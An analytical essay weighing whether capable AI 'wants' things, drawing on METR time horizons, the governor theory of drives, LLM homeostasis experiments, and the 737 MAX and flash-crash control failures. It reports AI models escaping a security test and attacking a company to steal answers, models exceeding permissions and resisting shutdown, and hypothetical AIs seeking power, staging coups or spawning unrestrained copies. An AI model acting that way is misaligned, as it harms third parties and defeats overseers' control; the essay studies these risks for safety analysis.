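As of late 2026, AI models often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, so we can check whether wanting has increased as Soares predicted. Much of the evidence about task length comes from METR, an organisation that tests AI models. According to a review of *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, METR paid people to attempt each task, with bonuses for speed or success, and worked out a typical time from those who succeeded. It then gave the same tasks to models. A model's time horizon is how long people typically take to do tasks that the model completes half the time.

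The horizon was two seconds for GPT-2, released in 2019. It was 50 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and nearly two hours for o3, both released in 2025. Over that period it doubled about every seven months. *METR Time Horizons* puts the recent pace at about tenfold a year, or a doubling roughly every three and a half months, and expects growth to slow once reinforcement learning takes up a sizeable share of spending on computing.

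Models that do this work are not stabilisers. They rely heavily on feedback, since when a program fails a test, the model tries to remove the error. But they also write out plans, consider several possible fixes and predict what each would do. They keep working towards a finished program despite failures, so they want it in Soares's sense. On this narrow point the evidence supports him, although Christiano never disputed it.

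They disagreed about whether people would be able to control those wants. *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (Booth, 2026) reports that in July 2026 OpenAI models broke out of a security test and attacked a real company. *OpenAI's accidental cyberattack against Hugging Face is science fiction that happened* (Willison, 2026) says they were apparently trying to cheat by stealing the test's answers. The attack matches Soares's warning about systems that get round obstacles to pursue something their makers didn't intend. It also fits Christiano's expectation that training on reward would make systems want things that correlate with reward, such as a good test score. It is evidence against the view that a prompt would always be enough to set a model's target, but it doesn't show that long tasks caused the behaviour.

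OpenAI then built a test of whether a model will exceed its permissions when given a difficult or impossible task. *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's announcement of a later model, reports that GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond the authorised target 48% of the time when it ran without its usual safeguards. GPT-6 Astra, which is more capable, never did. If overstepping came automatically with the ability to do hard tasks, Astra should have done it more often than Sol. The result also fits the finding that clearer instructions mostly stopped models from resisting shutdown. But OpenAI wrote this test in response to a known failure, and a model can learn to avoid one kind of failure without losing the general tendency behind it.

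This favours Christiano's side for now. Models have become much better at long tasks, and how far they respect limits seems to depend a good deal on training and instructions. Soares's side can reply that METR's tasks are long but tidy. Each has an answer that a grader can check, and the model fails only if it submits a wrong one. Running a company or a research programme for a year would involve many more surprises, and Soares expects wanting to matter most in that kind of work.

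That reply is reasonable, but it makes his claim hard to test. Christiano complained about this in 2023 and asked for an example of a task that AI wouldn't be able to do before it wanted things. He suspected that Soares's side would still be making the same argument after AI had sped up research tenfold. One commenter answered with a test that Soares had proposed earlier, which was to train a model only on text from before 1990 and ask it what superintelligent machines should do. The test is whether its answer includes the point that people can't simply write down everything they value and need some indirect method. That would test original thinking more than the ability to work for a long time, so longer time horizons are little evidence of whether a model could pass.

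People can control a model's wants more easily if they can see them, and they see them largely through the reasoning that models write out as they work. The defender of Soares who said that controllable wants are still wants placed much of his hope in keeping this reasoning honest and readable. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* measured how much the model can do without writing any reasoning down. Its horizon is probably between 15 and 40 minutes, though the estimate is rough because Astra got nearly every task right. The same group had forecast, using data up to April 2026, that models could pass seven minutes by 2028. A day-long project is far longer than Astra's horizon, so a model probably has to put much of its planning for one into words. But a skilled person can think through a fairly involved plan in half an hour, and Astra can do about that much work without leaving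 anything for people to read.

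## The human mind as a model: the proposal to build AI from governors

Humans want things and can carry out long, difficult projects, but they also stop pursuing things when they have enough. People who have eaten enough leave the table, and people with comfortable incomes often spend the evening watching television instead of trying to earn more. Some writers think this is because the mind consists largely of feedback loops, and that engineers could make powerful AI safer by building it the same way.

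### Loops that control other loops

William Powers, a control systems engineer, moved into psychology in the 1960s. In *Behavior: The Control of Perception* (1973), he argued that the feedback controller is the basic unit of the brain. The title means that a controller can control only what it senses, which is why a thermostat with a stuck thermometer can't regulate a room's temperature.

In Powers's perceptual control theory, the controllers form a hierarchy, and each one acts by changing the set points of those below it. The heated room settled at 16°C with the dial at 20. Suppose a woman who likes 20°C turns the dial up a little whenever she feels cold. She will stop at 25, because the room then settles at 20°C. Her error is the difference between the temperature she feels and the one she likes, and she corrects it by changing the heater's set point.

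Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* of Powers's work applies the idea to driving. A driver keeps a steady distance from the car in front by speeding up and slowing down when it does. On an icy road, a higher loop, which keeps the risk of an accident low, raises the distance loop's set point. The distance loop in turn changes the set point for muscle tension in the driver's foot, so no single loop has to compute the whole sequence.

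Powers proposed nine levels. The lowest three control muscle tension, the direction of movement and the position of the body. Higher levels control sequences such as walking, and the highest control principles and systems of belief. He explained tremors as oscillations in the lower levels, caused by controllers that overcorrect. Faults in the loops that control muscle tension produce a tremor of about ten cycles a second, and faults one level up produce one of about three. The reviewer liked this explanation but noted that Parkinson's tremor usually comes from damage to a different part of the brain from the one Powers had in mind.

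The reviewer was much more sceptical about the upper levels. If Lenin had a loop that controlled for communism, hiding his pen and paper should have made him do more for communism in some other way. But if he had become a rock star instead, a defender of the theory could say that he had been controlling his social status all along. The reviewer concluded that no one can prove or disprove claims about the upper levels.

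This limits what the theory can show about intelligence. The lower loops are close to being stabilisers. Feedback explains quite well how a driver keeps her distance, but it explains much less about how she chose her route.

### Drives that vote

*The Mind in the Wheel*, a 2025 series by the pseudonymous bloggers Slime Mold Time Mold, also starts from the thermostat. It proposes that each drive, such as hunger, pain or the need for company, is a feedback controller with its own set point. It calls these controllers governors and identifies emotions with their error signals, so that fear is the error signal of a governor that keeps danger low.

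A person has only one body, so something has to choose between the drives. Slime Mold Time Mold describe this as a vote. Each governor predicts how an action would change its error, and votes for actions that would shrink the error and against actions that would increase it. They also suggest that a "gate" cancels votes below a minimum, which would explain why people sometimes do nothing.

They don't know the exact formula, but a simple version shows how it might work. Let the votes equal the predicted change in error, and let the gate cancel anything below 2. Suppose a woman's hunger is at 6 and a sandwich would reduce it to 1, so going to the kitchen gets 5 votes. She is also tired, and getting up would increase her tiredness by 2, which gives 2 votes against. She goes, because 5 outweighs 2. Afterwards, another sandwich could reduce her hunger by at most 1, which is below the gate, so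 she stays in her chair.

Slime Mold Time Mold apply this to a study in which fourteen men ate pizza on two occasions. The men averaged about 1,500 calories when asked to eat until they were comfortably full, and more than 3,000 when asked to eat until they couldn't manage another bite. On the governor account, hunger stopped driving the men to eat at around 1,500 calories, and a wish to please the researchers kept them eating until fullness cancelled it out. The study measured only how much pizza the men ate, so it doesn't show whether this explanation is right. If we can add a governor to explain each new result, the theory will fit almost any result.

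They also deny that the brain adds everything up into a single quantity called reward. They imagine a mouse in a cage with a blue lever that cools it and a red lever that warms it. If all the mouse learned on a hot day was that blue is good and red is bad, it wouldn't know what to do when the cage got cold. On their account, one governor guards against heat and another against cold. Both learn that the blue lever cools the cage, but they vote in opposite ways on pressing it.

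Steven Byrnes, who wrote a long reply to the series, doesn't think such examples count against reward. Eating a doughnut when hungry and eating one when full are different things, so a brain can value them differently without contradiction. Byrnes's account also includes the information the mouse needs about what each lever does.

That information makes a governor more than a stabiliser. For instance, the pain governor votes against touching a hot stove while pain is still at zero. A mind built from governors plans by predicting the consequences of its possible actions and comparing them. If such an AI is safer than other planners, the reason must be the goals it plans for.

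Slime Mold Time Mold present all this as a proposal that still needs testing. The psychologist Adam Mastroianni, a friend of theirs, wrote in Experimental History that it's "maybe right" and "probably wrong", but that it contains something important.

### The argument for building minimisers

Slime Mold Time Mold give three reasons why it is dangerous to design AI agents to maximise a reward, as engineers usually do. The reward often fails to capture what its designers meant, as when a program rewarded for designing fast-moving creatures made very tall ones that gained speed by falling over. Complicated goals are even harder to specify, and if an AI picks up its goal in training, nobody may know what the goal is. They think the most serious problem is that no amount of reward is enough for a maximiser, so it always has a reason to get more.

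They argue that every intelligence we know of works differently. Humans and other animals try to bring a set of errors down to zero, and rest when all the errors are near zero. Someone on a beach in Tahiti with a cold drink and water at the perfect temperature is mostly happy to stay there. Since nobody has seen an intelligent maximiser, they aren't sure one is possible, and they recommend building AI from governors instead.

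Their main example is a postal service. If it rewards an AI for every parcel delivered, the AI has a reason to deliver as many as possible, by any means, under the loosest possible definition of "parcel". They think this would probably end with the destruction of all life on Earth. If the AI minimises delivery time instead, it might stage a coup to stop anyone from sending parcels, but it would have nothing left to do once there were no parcels.

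The example is a large concession, because a coup is a seizure of power and this one would leave the postal service with no deliveries. A badly chosen error signal can therefore fail to capture what its designers meant, just as a badly chosen reward can. The only claimed advantage is that the damage would have a limit.

They expect critics to bring up instrumental convergence, and answer by pointing to people and animals. Humans, dogs, deer, mice and squid don't spend all their free time gathering resources. A governor may vote for getting more power if the creature needs it to correct an error, but if the creature already has enough, the governor will vote to correct the error straight away.

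The proposal makes an exception for systems that control a rate of growth. Suppose a greenhouse starts with 100 plants and an AI has to double the number every week. After 20 weeks it needs about 105 million plants, and after a year about 450 quadrillion. The AI could keep its error at zero every week and still take over the planet. An error-minimiser therefore has limited effects only if the quantity it controls stays constant.

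The claim that all known intelligences are minimisers is also open to dispute. According to *Reinforcement Learning, Bit by Bit* (2021), Harry Klopf argued in 1982 that theories based on keeping a variable near a desired point were too limiting to explain intelligence, which he thought required maximising open-ended objectives. Slime Mold Time Mold themselves have trouble explaining curiosity, since satisfying it often makes people more curious. They suggest it may be a special drive that votes for whichever actions have the least predictable results. If so, at least one drive in the human mind doesn't push an error towards zero, and that drive plausibly has a lot to do with intelligence.

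### Byrnes on the brain

Byrnes agrees that feedback control is important in the brain, but he objects to Slime Mold Time Mold using it to explain everything. Similarly, the shoulder has a ball-and-socket joint and the kidney filters blood, but we don't need a grand theory of the body to unite the two.

Byrnes tests this picture of the mind against well-studied neurons in the hypothalamus that help to produce hunger. A hormone from an empty stomach excites them, while a hormone from a full gut and another from fat cells inhibit them. When active, they affect pain tolerance, body heat production and the motivation to eat. This is feedback, but it's hard to find one place where the brain subtracts a measured value from a set point. Byrnes recommends looking up "settling points", the levels at which opposing influences happen to balance.

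The heated room has a set point of 20°C but a settling point of 16°C. A settling point moves when conditions change, as the room's did in the cold snap. If human drives have settling points, the level at which a person feels satisfied depends partly on her surroundings. An AI modelled on those drives might stop at a safe level in the laboratory but at a quite different level elsewhere.

He also rejects the idea that emotions are error signals, because angry people often look for more reasons to be angry, whereas an error signal should lead them to reduce the error. His objection about planning ahead is weaker. He sometimes avoids drinking water so that he won't need the toilet later, and he asks how a bladder governor could cause this while its error is zero. Slime Mold Time Mold say that governors respond to predicted errors, and Byrnes allows that he may have misunderstood them on this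 point.

The most important disagreement for AI is about where intelligence comes from. According to Byrnes, innate drives in the hypothalamus and brainstem help determine what a person finds good or bad, while a separate learning system, which includes the cortex, builds a model of the world and makes plans. He thinks the danger lies in working out how to build something like the cortex, and that the governor theory is mostly about the hypothalamus. If he is right, feedback loops may supply many of a person's goals but not the ability to achieve difficult ones.

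### Is a minimiser just a maximiser with the sign changed?

Byrnes calls the contrast between maximising and minimising "kind of irrelevant", because maximising X is the same as minimising −X, or 1/X if X is positive. The algebra is correct. For example, an AI that maximises the number of parcels delivered, N, also minimises −N.

But −N has no lowest value. After a million parcels it is −1,000,000, and one more delivery lowers it again. Total delay can't fall below zero, so an AI that minimises delay can finish. *Reinforcement Learning, Bit by Bit* similarly notes that minimising an objective that can't be negative suggests a definite end, while maximising it doesn't. So changing the sign doesn't remove the difference that Slime Mold Time Mold care about.

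The version with 1/N is a bigger problem for their argument. It can't fall below zero either, but it never reaches zero: it is 0.01 after 100 parcels and 0.001 after 1,000. An AI that minimised 1/N would be reducing a number towards zero, as they recommend, and would always have a reason to deliver another parcel. Their argument therefore needs an error that can reach zero and stay there.

Byrnes comes closer to their real point when he contrasts solvable problems, such as putting three paperclips in a bin, with open-ended ones, such as making as much money as possible. He accepts that the difference matters, but doubts that it will protect anyone. Developers who try to give an AI a solvable goal might accidentally give it an open-ended one, and other people will choose open-ended goals on purpose.

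He also distinguishes balancing a quantity from inventing a strategy. A warehouse manager can have too much stock or too little. In the simplest case, any small change towards the best amount is an improvement, so a feedback controller can find that amount. Sweating and shivering regulate body temperature in a similar way. Making a billion dollars or winning at chess may require steps that make things worse at first, such as giving up a piece to win later. Mathematicians call the first kind of problem convex and the second non-convex.

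This distinction is independent of the one about when to stop. Making exactly a billion dollars is a solvable problem with a definite end, but it still takes planning and creativity. Slime Mold Time Mold cite thermostats, cruise control and satellites as evidence that control systems can be very stable. That evidence comes mostly from balancing problems, while people want advanced AI for problems that need planning and creativity.

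### Would an error-minimiser want more power?

An AI that looks ahead can't be sure that its error will stay at zero. Suppose a failure next year would produce an error of 100, and the AI's present resources leave a 1% chance of it, so the expected error is 1. With more resources, the chance falls to 0.1% and the expected error to 0.1, so a pure error-minimiser prefers to have them. Even more resources might reduce the chance to 0.01%. The expected error keeps shrinking without reaching zero, as 1/N does.

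One of Slime Mold Time Mold's readers objected to the postal example. The reader argued that if the AI can plan a coup to stop parcels, it can also plan to control as much matter as possible so that nothing like a parcel can ever exist again, which would make it a maximiser in practice.

A penalty for effort can solve the problem in this example. Suppose the penalty is 0.5 for each tenfold cut in the risk. The first cut saves 0.9, so the AI makes it. The next would save only 0.09, so the AI stops. A gate that cancels any expected improvement below 1 also works, and the AI won't make even the first cut. The gate is therefore the part of the governor theory that might restrain a planning AI, although Slime Mold Time Mold's argument about AI doesn't mention it.

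Both remedies weaken as the stakes rise. If failure would produce an error of 10,000, the first three cuts save 90, 9 and 0.9. An AI with the effort cost would now make all three, and an AI with the gate would make two.

Byrnes's example of a man called Joe has this structure. Joe runs a startup, programs robots in his garage and campaigns to repair the local playground. Then a mob boss credibly threatens to murder his two young children in exactly ten years. Joe will try to get money for security guards and befriend the police chief, and he will take care to stay alive. He will also protect his goal, so if he hears that LSD or Buddhist enlightenment might make him more accepting of the world as it is, he'll avoid both. Feedback loops control Joe as much as anyone else, but he does nearly everything that instrumental convergence predicts.

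Joe's case refutes the flat statement that instrumental convergence "is not a problem for cybernetic agents", but not the more careful version, because Slime Mold Time Mold accept that people seek power when they need it to correct an error. The remaining disagreement is about how often an AI would need power for that reason. An AI that people use for ordinary chores might seldom need it, while one that has to make a ten-year project succeed would need it from the first day.

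The evidence that people rest doesn't settle this. Byrnes thinks most people don't pursue power aggressively because they have innate social and moral drives that make them want to fit in, and because they're lazy. Deer and squid rest too, without human morals, which seems to favour Slime Mold Time Mold. But a squid can't plan ten years ahead, so it wouldn't gather power for a distant goal whatever its drives. Humans are the only good test case, and some of them, such as Hitler, whom both sides mention, do seek power without any obvious limit.

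An AI could in principle be designed to be lazy. Byrnes imagines asking an AI to improve a solar cell. A lazy one would run some simulations, use the laboratory it had and submit a decent design. A tireless one might steal trade secrets and stop people from switching it off, just to raise the efficiency from 23% to 23.1%. To show that such persistence is less absurd than it sounds, he points out that he has already eaten 40,000 meals and still wants another. The comparison only partly works, because hunger comes back every few hours and each meal corrects a new error, so his appetite never ends but doesn't grow.

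He sees two problems with lazy AI. One is that a competitor will build a tireless AI that earns more money. This is much like Gwern's argument about tools and agents. It shows that a lazy AI might not protect the world from other designs, but not that the lazy design is itself unsafe.

The other problem is that a lazy AI might delete the part of its code that makes it lazy, or start a copy without that part. Byrnes compares this to a person taking Adderall, a stimulant that helps with concentration. The AI in the earlier example stopped after one cut because the next would have taken 0.5 in effort. If starting a tireless copy takes only 0.05, and the copy then removes nearly all of the remaining expected error of 0.1, the lazy AI does better by its own measure.

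A gate works slightly better. For the AI that made no cuts, a copy would save just under 1, which the gate cancels. But if the AI expects to do 100 such tasks, the copy would save nearly 100 in total and easily pass the gate. Designers could make everything the copy does, including the money it spends and the people it harms, count as the AI's own errors. That would remove much of the incentive to make a copy, but the designers would then have to specify all of those errors correctly, which Slime Mold Time Mold hoped to avoid by giving up rewards.

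### What happened when AI had to stop at enough

Nobody in this exchange had built a capable AI from governors. Roland Pihlakas and colleagues ran a related test of whether existing AI systems stay within a task's limits.

Pihlakas and Kuriakose (2025), in *BioBlue*, gave GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku four simple tasks, with ten runs of 100 steps for each model. In one task, the model had to hold a single variable steady, as a thermostat does. The variable was a bodily level that drifted at random, and the model tried to keep it near a target by choosing how much to eat at each step. After every choice, the model saw its results and a reward, which was lower if the level was too high or too low. Both models largely succeeded at this task.

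The models often failed when they had to manage two independent levels, each with a target of 100. If a level was too high, the model only had to stop eating and wait. In one run, GPT-4o-mini started well, then ate more and more of one resource, usually five units more each time. At step 99 it was eating 325 units, when that level was 10,984 above its target. In the steps from this run that the paper prints, the other level stayed within ten of its target.

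Another task had no upper limits, but each extra unit of a resource earned a smaller reward than the last. The model could collect ten units per step and did best by dividing them between two resources. In one run, Claude 3.5 Haiku collected ten units of the first resource at every step from step 11 onwards and finished with 1,076 units of it and 154 of the other. Pihlakas, Kuriakose and Datta Gupta report in *Systematic runaway-optimiser-like LLM failure modes* that telling the models to balance the two resources helped considerably but didn't end the failures. Once a model had gone wrong, it usually didn't recover.

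The researchers say these failures resemble runaway optimisers. They do in one sense, but a system maximising its reward would have stopped, because eating 325 units made the reward worse. One explanation the researchers suggest is that the models were imitating their own earlier answers. That fits this run well, because its last few large helpings were 310, 315, 320 and 325, a series that a language model can easily continue. The model seems to have followed its own earlier answers more than the level it was supposed to control.

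It's hard to say how common such failures are, because Pihlakas and Kuriakose give examples but no overall scores. Both models are also small, date from 2024, and answered only with numbers. Newer models that reason before answering might do much better.

Pihlakas (2024), in *From Homeostasis to Resource Sharing*, does report average scores, from a world of 5×5 squares where an agent moves around for 400 steps. He compared GPT-4o-mini with DQN, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm, and with an agent that followed rules he had written by hand. These are some of the scores, using the smaller of two image-processing networks for DQN:

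| Task | Random moves | GPT-4o-mini | DQN | Handwritten rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eat as much as possible | 0.85 | 19.95 | 19.88 | 19.90 |
| Eat enough but not too much | −90.75 | −92.75 | −91.56 | 8.20 |
| Eat and drink enough but not too much | −181.76 | −185.50 | −184.34 | 16.12 |
| Eat food that regrows | 9.04 | 1.05 | 1.54 | 0.64 |

GPT-4o-mini and DQN scored almost perfectly when more was always better, but slightly worse than random when both too little and too much were penalised. The language model had only one trial per task, so its scores could be due to chance. DQN's failure is harder to dismiss because it had 100 trials, with about a million training steps in each. The scores combine the penalties for too little and too much, so they don't show that the agents overate. But they support Byrnes's warning that an AI given a limited goal may not respect the limit.

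The handwritten rules did not have this problem. They made the agent eat when its level was low and stop when it was high, which is ordinary feedback. But they did worst of all when food had to regrow, because the agent found the food quickly and ate it before it could spread. The random agent took a while to find its first meal, and by then food had grown all over the map.

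## Accidents: harm from loops that pursued nothing

The agent that ate its food before any could regrow did its damage in a simulation, but real control loops with no more foresight have helped to kill hundreds of people and crash a stock market. The loss of two Boeing 737 MAX airliners in 2018 and 2019 and the "flash crash" in American markets on 6 May 2010 are especially useful cases for testing whether a system without goals would be safe, because official investigators reconstructed both in great detail.

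### The 737 MAX

Boeing gave the 737 MAX larger engines than earlier 737s, and its tests showed that this would change how the aircraft handled with its nose high. Boeing added software called MCAS (the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System) so that the MAX would handle like earlier 737s and pilots wouldn't need extra simulator training. MCAS moved the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, which tilts to push the nose up or down. Pilots can also move the stabiliser with switches on the control wheel, and they call this trimming.

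MCAS responded mainly to the angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the oncoming air. If this angle gets too large, the wing stalls and loses lift. When a pilot was flying by hand with the flaps retracted and the measured angle rose above a threshold, MCAS tilted the stabiliser to lower the nose. MCAS moved the stabiliser back once the measured angle had fallen far enough. The aircraft had one angle-of-attack sensor on each side, but MCAS used only one of them on each flight.

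On 29 October 2018, Lion Air flight 610 took off from Jakarta with 189 people on board. Indonesia's transport safety committee, KNKT, found that the left sensor, which MCAS was using, read about 21° too high. At one point the right sensor read −3° and the left one 18°. Lowering the nose reduced the false reading, but for it to fall to 10°, for example, the air would have had to meet the wing at −11°.

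When the crew retracted the flaps, MCAS pushed the nose down for about ten seconds. They extended the flaps again, which disabled MCAS, and retracted them less than three minutes later. From then on the captain countered each push with his trim switches. Trimming stopped and reset MCAS, but if the reading was still high after five seconds, it started again. KNKT's *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019) lists 26 activations in the last six and a half minutes of the flight, and AirInsight gives the same count.

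MCAS understandably looked like the pilots' opponent, and even KNKT wrote that the software "continues to work against them". On earlier 737s, pulling back on the control column had always stopped automatic nose-down trim. Boeing disabled this feature while MCAS was active, because MCAS was meant to work while a pilot was pulling the nose up.

Near the end of the flight, the captain handed control to the first officer after keeping the aircraft at roughly 5,000 feet for several minutes. He didn't mention how much trimming it needed. Six seconds after the first officer said he had control, MCAS pushed for eight seconds, longer than any of the previous 21 pushes. A push usually lasted until a pilot interrupted it, and the first officer interrupted later and more briefly than the captain had, so the long push didn't mean that MCAS had timed it to the handover. Over the next 48 seconds MCAS pushed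 for about 23 seconds in total, and the first officer trimmed against it for about ten. By then he was pulling on the column with a force of more than 90 pounds, and the aircraft was falling at over 10,000 feet a minute. It crashed, killing everyone on board.

The captain's trimming was part of the loop. KNKT points out that if the pilots had stopped using the electric trim, they would have stopped resetting MCAS. An opponent trying to crash the aircraft wouldn't have needed the pilots to restart it. By Soares's behavioural standard, MCAS wanted something, if only a little, since it kept returning to the same action despite interference. But it worked to lower a sensor reading, and nothing in it represented a dive.

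The night before, another crew had flown the same aircraft with the same bad sensor. After 12 activations, they used the switches that cut power to the stabiliser's motor. They moved the stabiliser by hand for the rest of the flight and landed safely.

### What people did

MCAS repeated a fixed response to a false reading. People were responsible for the false reading, the strength of the response and the pilots' ignorance of it. KNKT concluded that a repair company in Florida had most likely miscalibrated the sensor. The engineer who fitted it in Bali didn't record the results of the installation test, which should have revealed the fault. The crew who switched off the trim motor didn't report that they had done so, or that their stall warning had gone off throughout the flight.

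Boeing had classed an unwanted MCAS activation as a "major" failure, which is less serious than "hazardous" or "catastrophic", so the rules didn't require its most rigorous safety analysis. Boeing assumed that pilots would respond correctly within three seconds. Its engineers and test pilots discussed repeated activations but judged them no worse than a single one, because they expected pilots to counter each push using the trim controls. Boeing also proposed leaving MCAS out of the pilots' manual, and the American regulator, the FAA, agreed. An alert meant to warn the crew when the two sensors disagreed didn't work on this aircraft.

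On 10 March 2019 an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed, killing 157 people, according to Airways. Ethiopia's investigators blamed repeated nose-down commands from MCAS after a false angle-of-attack reading, according to AeroInside's *Ethiopian B38M near Bishoftu on Mar 10th 2019, impacted terrain after departure*. The American accident investigators, the NTSB, accepted that MCAS was a factor, but AVweb's *NTSB Challenges Ethiopian Aviation Authority On Max Crash Final Report* says they also blamed the crew's management of the flight and the airline's poor preparation. Aviation Week's *Ethiopian-Led 737 MAX Probe Ignores Human Factors Issues* reports that some people involved in the investigation thought the pilots' performance mattered even more than the design. The two sides disagree about how to divide the blame, but both accept that MCAS pushed the nose down when it shouldn't have.

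Boeing said that MCAS would now act only if both sensors agreed, would act only once in response to a false reading, and would never push harder than a pilot could counter with the column. These changes are simple, and none requires the system to predict anything. Like the timer that cuts off a heater with a stuck thermometer, they only require an engineer to think of the fault in time.

### The flash crash

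On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, a large investor wanted to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts worth about $4.1 billion. Traders use these contracts to bet on the future value of the S&P 500 index of American shares. According to a New York Times article cited in Posner's *SEC/CFTC Report on Market Crash*, the seller was the mutual fund company Waddell & Reed.

The fund used a computer program to do the selling. Staff of two American regulators, the SEC and the CFTC, investigated what followed, and the CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events* page lists the findings they released in September 2010. The program was a feedback controller that set its pace of selling to a share of recent trading volume, without regard to price or time. This rule is normally sensible, because heavy trading usually means there are plenty of willing buyers.

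The rule failed because the program's own sales added to the volume it was measuring. High-frequency traders, whose computers buy and sell within moments, bought the first contracts the program sold, then began reselling them, often to each other. According to CNNMoney (2010), the program responded to the higher volume by placing more sell orders.

Suppose such a program sells 9 contracts for every 100 that changed hands in the previous minute, and unrelated trading accounts for 10,000 contracts a minute. If nobody resells what the program sells, the volume settles at 10,000/(1 − 0.09), or about 11,000, and the program sells about 990 a minute. If each of its contracts changes hands five times within the minute, the volume settles at 10,000/(1 − 0.45), or about 18,200, and the program sells about 1,640. If each changes hands twelve times, the program's sales alone generate 108% of the previous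 minute's volume, so the volume keeps growing and the program sells faster every minute until its order runs out. This calculation leaves out price changes, which the program also ignored.

According to Posner, a sale of this size would usually have taken about five hours, but this one took 20 minutes. At its lowest point the Dow Jones index of leading shares was down nearly 990 points, 9.1% below where it had started the day. The steepest part of the fall in E-minis was too fast for anyone to react to. Duffy (2010), testifying to the Senate for CME, which runs the E-mini market, said the price dropped 12.75 points, more than 1%, in about half a second.

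That drop triggered an automatic safeguard, which paused trading in E-minis for five seconds so that buyers could return. CME Group testified that the contracts stopped falling when the pause began, and that shares reached their low later. Prices then recovered quickly. The pause broke the chain of falling prices without switching off the selling program.

### How far was the program to blame?

CME Group disputed that its market had gone wrong. It counted 5.7 million E-mini contracts traded that day, 1.6 million of them in the hour of the crash. The program's 75,000 contracts were about 1.3% of the day's total and less than 5% of that hour's. Duffy also said that several participants made the sales behind the half-second drop.

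These percentages probably understate the program's influence. A trader who buys a contract and sells it a moment later takes part in two trades but puts no lasting pressure on the price, whereas the program only sold. Much of the volume that makes its share look small may also have come from other traders reselling the contracts it had sold.

But Bart Chilton, a CFTC commissioner, thought there was "no one culprit". In *Crash Cart*, Chilton (2010) noted that bad economic news from Europe had made traders nervous all day, and that sellers were already struggling to find buyers when the program started. It seems most likely that the program turned a bad afternoon into a crash, and that other programs, and the people who had let this one ignore the price, contributed a lot.

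Chilton also described how the trouble spread to other markets within minutes, as traders tried to profit from price differences between them. This counts against Slime Mold Time Mold's claim that control systems fail only locally. The program had a limited job, but other traders' systems were connected to the same prices.

### Would a planner have been worse?

Neither loop behaved like the power-seeking agents that people worry about. MCAS did nothing to protect itself from the switches that cut off the trim motor, and it didn't wait until the aircraft was too low to recover before pushing the nose down. The selling program didn't try to get more contracts to sell once it had finished, and neither loop hid anything. A planner that wanted the nose down, or wanted to keep selling, would have had reasons to do these things if it could. By contrast, the OpenAI models that broke out of a security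 test in July 2026 got past barriers that people had put in their way.

If Hägele and colleagues are right that AI failures will look more like industrial accidents, this is partly good news. Boeing's repair can work because MCAS will never look for a way round it, whereas a planner would treat the repair as an obstacle. Testing is also easier, because MCAS will respond to the same false reading in the same way in a simulator as in the air, while a planner that recognises a test can behave differently. A more capable stabiliser would still have these advantages, since getting better at regulating something doesn't make it better at deceiving its testers.

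Tests are only useful if people run the right ones. The Los Angeles Times' *Boeing Max design and pilot failures blamed for Lion Air crash* (2019) reported that Boeing's simulator tests never included the repeated activations that happened on the Lion Air flight.

A loop can become more dangerous without becoming any smarter or any closer to having a goal. Boeing originally let MCAS move the stabiliser by 0.6° at a time, then raised this to 2.5° during development. The stabiliser could move 4.2° in the nose-down direction, so the change cut the number of uncorrected movements needed to get there from seven to two. The same bad sensor could then do far more harm.

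The number of systems in use also affects how many failures occur. KNKT estimated that about 250 of these aircraft had flown 500,000 hours in total by the time of the Lion Air crash, with one such sensor failure. One failure is too few to establish a rate, but if the rate held, a fleet ten times as large would be expected to have ten failures in the same period. Copies of an AI system could likewise share a fault, and if they all received the same misleading input, they could fail together without conspiring.

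An off switch can fail to prevent harm even when a loop doesn't resist being switched off, if the loop acts faster than people can understand it or if they depend on it so heavily that they hesitate to stop it. The crew on the night before the Lion Air 610 crash took three minutes and 40 seconds to work out that they should use their off switch, and the Lion Air 610 crew never did. Boeing sent airlines a bulletin about the procedure eight days after that crash, but the Ethiopian aircraft still crashed four months later. In the flash crash, people would have had half a second to intervene.

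Better prediction might have prevented both accidents. A controller that could predict the effect of its pushes might have detected that the aircraft was losing height at high speed while one sensor still reported a steep angle of attack, and identified the sensor as faulty. A selling program that could predict its effect on the price could have slowed down, if its designers had made the price part of its objective. Without prediction, a system can't plan against people, but it also can't foresee an accident.
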